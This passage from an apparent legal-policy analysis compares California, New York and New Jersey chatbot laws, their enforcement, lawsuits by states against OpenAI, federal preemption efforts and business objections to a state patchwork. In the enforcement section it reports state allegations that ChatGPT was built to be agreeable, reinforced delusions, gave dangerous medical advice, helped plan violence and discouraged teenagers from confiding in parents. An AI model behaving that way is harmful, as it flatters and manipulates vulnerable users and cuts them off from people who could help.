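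California included a cap in a social media law that Governor Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that large platforms that fail to take ordinary care and injure a child will owe $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages if that is more. A cap that high would not change the example above, because it takes 200 violations against one child to reach it.

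### Enforcement so far

Nobody appears to have won a case under SB 243 or a penalty under Article 47. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits, but the best known, brought by Adam Raine's parents, relies on product liability law and concerns his death in 2025, before SB 243 took effect.

States have mostly used consumer protection laws that predate chatbots. Kentucky's attorney general reportedly filed the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company, according to *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, an early 2026 note by the law firm Nelson Mullins. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more followed on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated, but each filed a separate lawsuit in its own state's courts. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States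 Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arizona says ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had shared with it (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Some also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, a stronger restriction than any in the California, New York or New Jersey measures.

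OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for teenagers, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. A low average is compatible with the allegations, which are about the users who came to serious harm.

These cases are mainly about whether OpenAI was honest about ChatGPT's safety. The states accuse it of selling a dangerous product while telling the public it was safe, so the result may depend on what the company said and what it knew. The states therefore don't have to prove that a chatbot is legally a product. A5607 would fill a gap these cases leave, because a company that was frank about its chatbot's dangers could still be liable in New Jersey for an injury.

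The approach has already worked against Meta. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties because the company had told the public its platforms were safe for children. In August, a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. New Mexico's law allows at most $5,000 per violation, the same figure as A5607, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. Nearly every state shared in a separate settlement with Meta worth up to $18 billion.

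New York is leading a 42-state investigation of OpenAI that covers safety and privacy. The state's attorney general may therefore examine whether ChatGPT complies with general consumer law before bringing any case under Article 48.

### Users who cross state lines

Pizarro reported that the Assembly committee that approved A5607 left the bill's geographic reach unclear. The model bill also doesn't specify where a user must be, but it lets public officials seek money only on behalf of the state's residents.

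Article 48 is much clearer about where it applies. It covers conduct at least partly in New York, and treats conduct as wholly outside the state if the user is physically elsewhere. A teenager from Manhattan will therefore lose its protection while in New Jersey, and visitors to New York will be covered during their stay. The company's location makes no difference under Article 48 or SB 243.

A court would probably limit A5607 to New Jersey, but the limit could depend on where the user is, where the user lives or where the company is based. Suppose a Trenton resident asks a chatbot about her insomnia while visiting Pennsylvania. New York's approach, which depends on the user's location, would not protect her there. A rule based on her home address would still cover her, and a rule based on the company's location might also cover a user in Ohio if the company were in Newark.

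The user's physical location is a suitable test for Article 48, because a banned feature operates during a conversation, but it is less suitable for A5607's privacy rules. A company stores one log for each user, and it would make little sense to delete the messages she wrote in Trenton after two years but keep the ones she wrote in Pennsylvania. Residence would be a better test for chat logs, and the sponsors could specify it in a sentence or two. Companies that charge for their chatbots usually have the user's billing address.

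### Federal pressure on state laws

The Trump administration would prefer that states not regulate AI. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with burdensome ones. Nelson Mullins notes that the order can't override state law the way an act of Congress can. A5607 could therefore still pass and take effect, and the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law was unconstitutional to block it.

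The order lists two grounds for such challenges. One is the First Amendment, which companies can also raise in their own defence. The other is interstate commerce, because the Constitution limits how far a state can burden trade with other states or regulate what happens beyond its borders. A5607's vague reach would be a weakness on the second ground, because the task force could argue that New Jersey was trying to regulate conversations in Ohio. New York has a good answer to the same argument in Article 48's location rule.

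There are no reports that the task force has sued over any of the four California and New York laws. The funding threat may matter more for a bill that hasn't passed, since it can discourage legislators without a court ruling. A5607 is now before the Appropriations Committee, whose members must consider the state's finances.

Unlike the president, Congress could pass a federal chatbot law that overrides state laws, or one that sets a minimum and lets states go further. In his December order, the president asked officials to draft a law that overrides state laws but spares state protections for children. Such a law would probably leave Adam's Law and Article 48 in force. A5607 would be more vulnerable, because most of its rules protect adults too. The eight lawsuits against OpenAI might survive even a broad federal law on AI, since they rely on consumer protection rules that apply to every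 business.

No such law looked close to passing in late October, when ABC News described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. By then, the governors of both states had signed their second chatbot laws despite the president's warning.

### The patchwork objection

Business groups argue that a chatbot available everywhere shouldn't have to follow different rules in each state. Jack Ramirez of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association made this argument to an Assembly committee on 19 October, the day A5607 advanced, though he was speaking about three other AI bills, including A5090. Seewald (2026), in *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*, reports that Ramirez was most worried about A5275, which would require some AI developers to make disclosures to the state attorney general. He said the costs would hurt small and medium-sized AI companies, and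 that some firms might not offer their products in New Jersey. His association wants a single federal framework.

The bills' sponsor, Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy, answered that companies will take stronger measures if civil liability threatens their profits. That is a good argument for liability, but it doesn't explain why New Jersey should impose it. A better argument for state laws is that the uniform federal rules businesses ask for don't exist. Senator Padilla made this argument for Adam's Law, saying California was filling a void left by Washington. If a state waited for Congress, its residents would have only the protections companies chose to offer.

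Some of the differences may also shrink. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News that other states could copy the California or New York approach when their legislatures return in 2027, which would leave companies with a few patterns to follow instead of fifty. Ross Barnes told Giella that companies may also build to the strictest standard. They may also push for common rules. Levy reports that Meta quickly urged competitors to adopt similar safety measures after it agreed to its settlement.

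The measures compared here mostly don't force a company to break one state's law to obey another's, which is the situation where the objection would be strongest. The three-year rule on preserving records in Adam's Law could conflict with A5607's two-year limit on chat logs. A5607 makes an exception for logs that the law requires a company to keep, which should resolve the conflict as long as "law" includes California's. A company can obey both New York's and California's limits on memory by leaving memory off for every child.

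The cost to small companies is a more serious concern. OpenAI can pay lawyers to track every state's rules and can survive a $10 million penalty. A start-up with 1,000 users in New Jersey, facing a penalty of between $5,000 and $150 million for one mistake, might sensibly block users in the state, as Ramirez warned. Defining a violation in A5607 would do more to keep such companies serving New Jersey than halving the $5,000 penalty.
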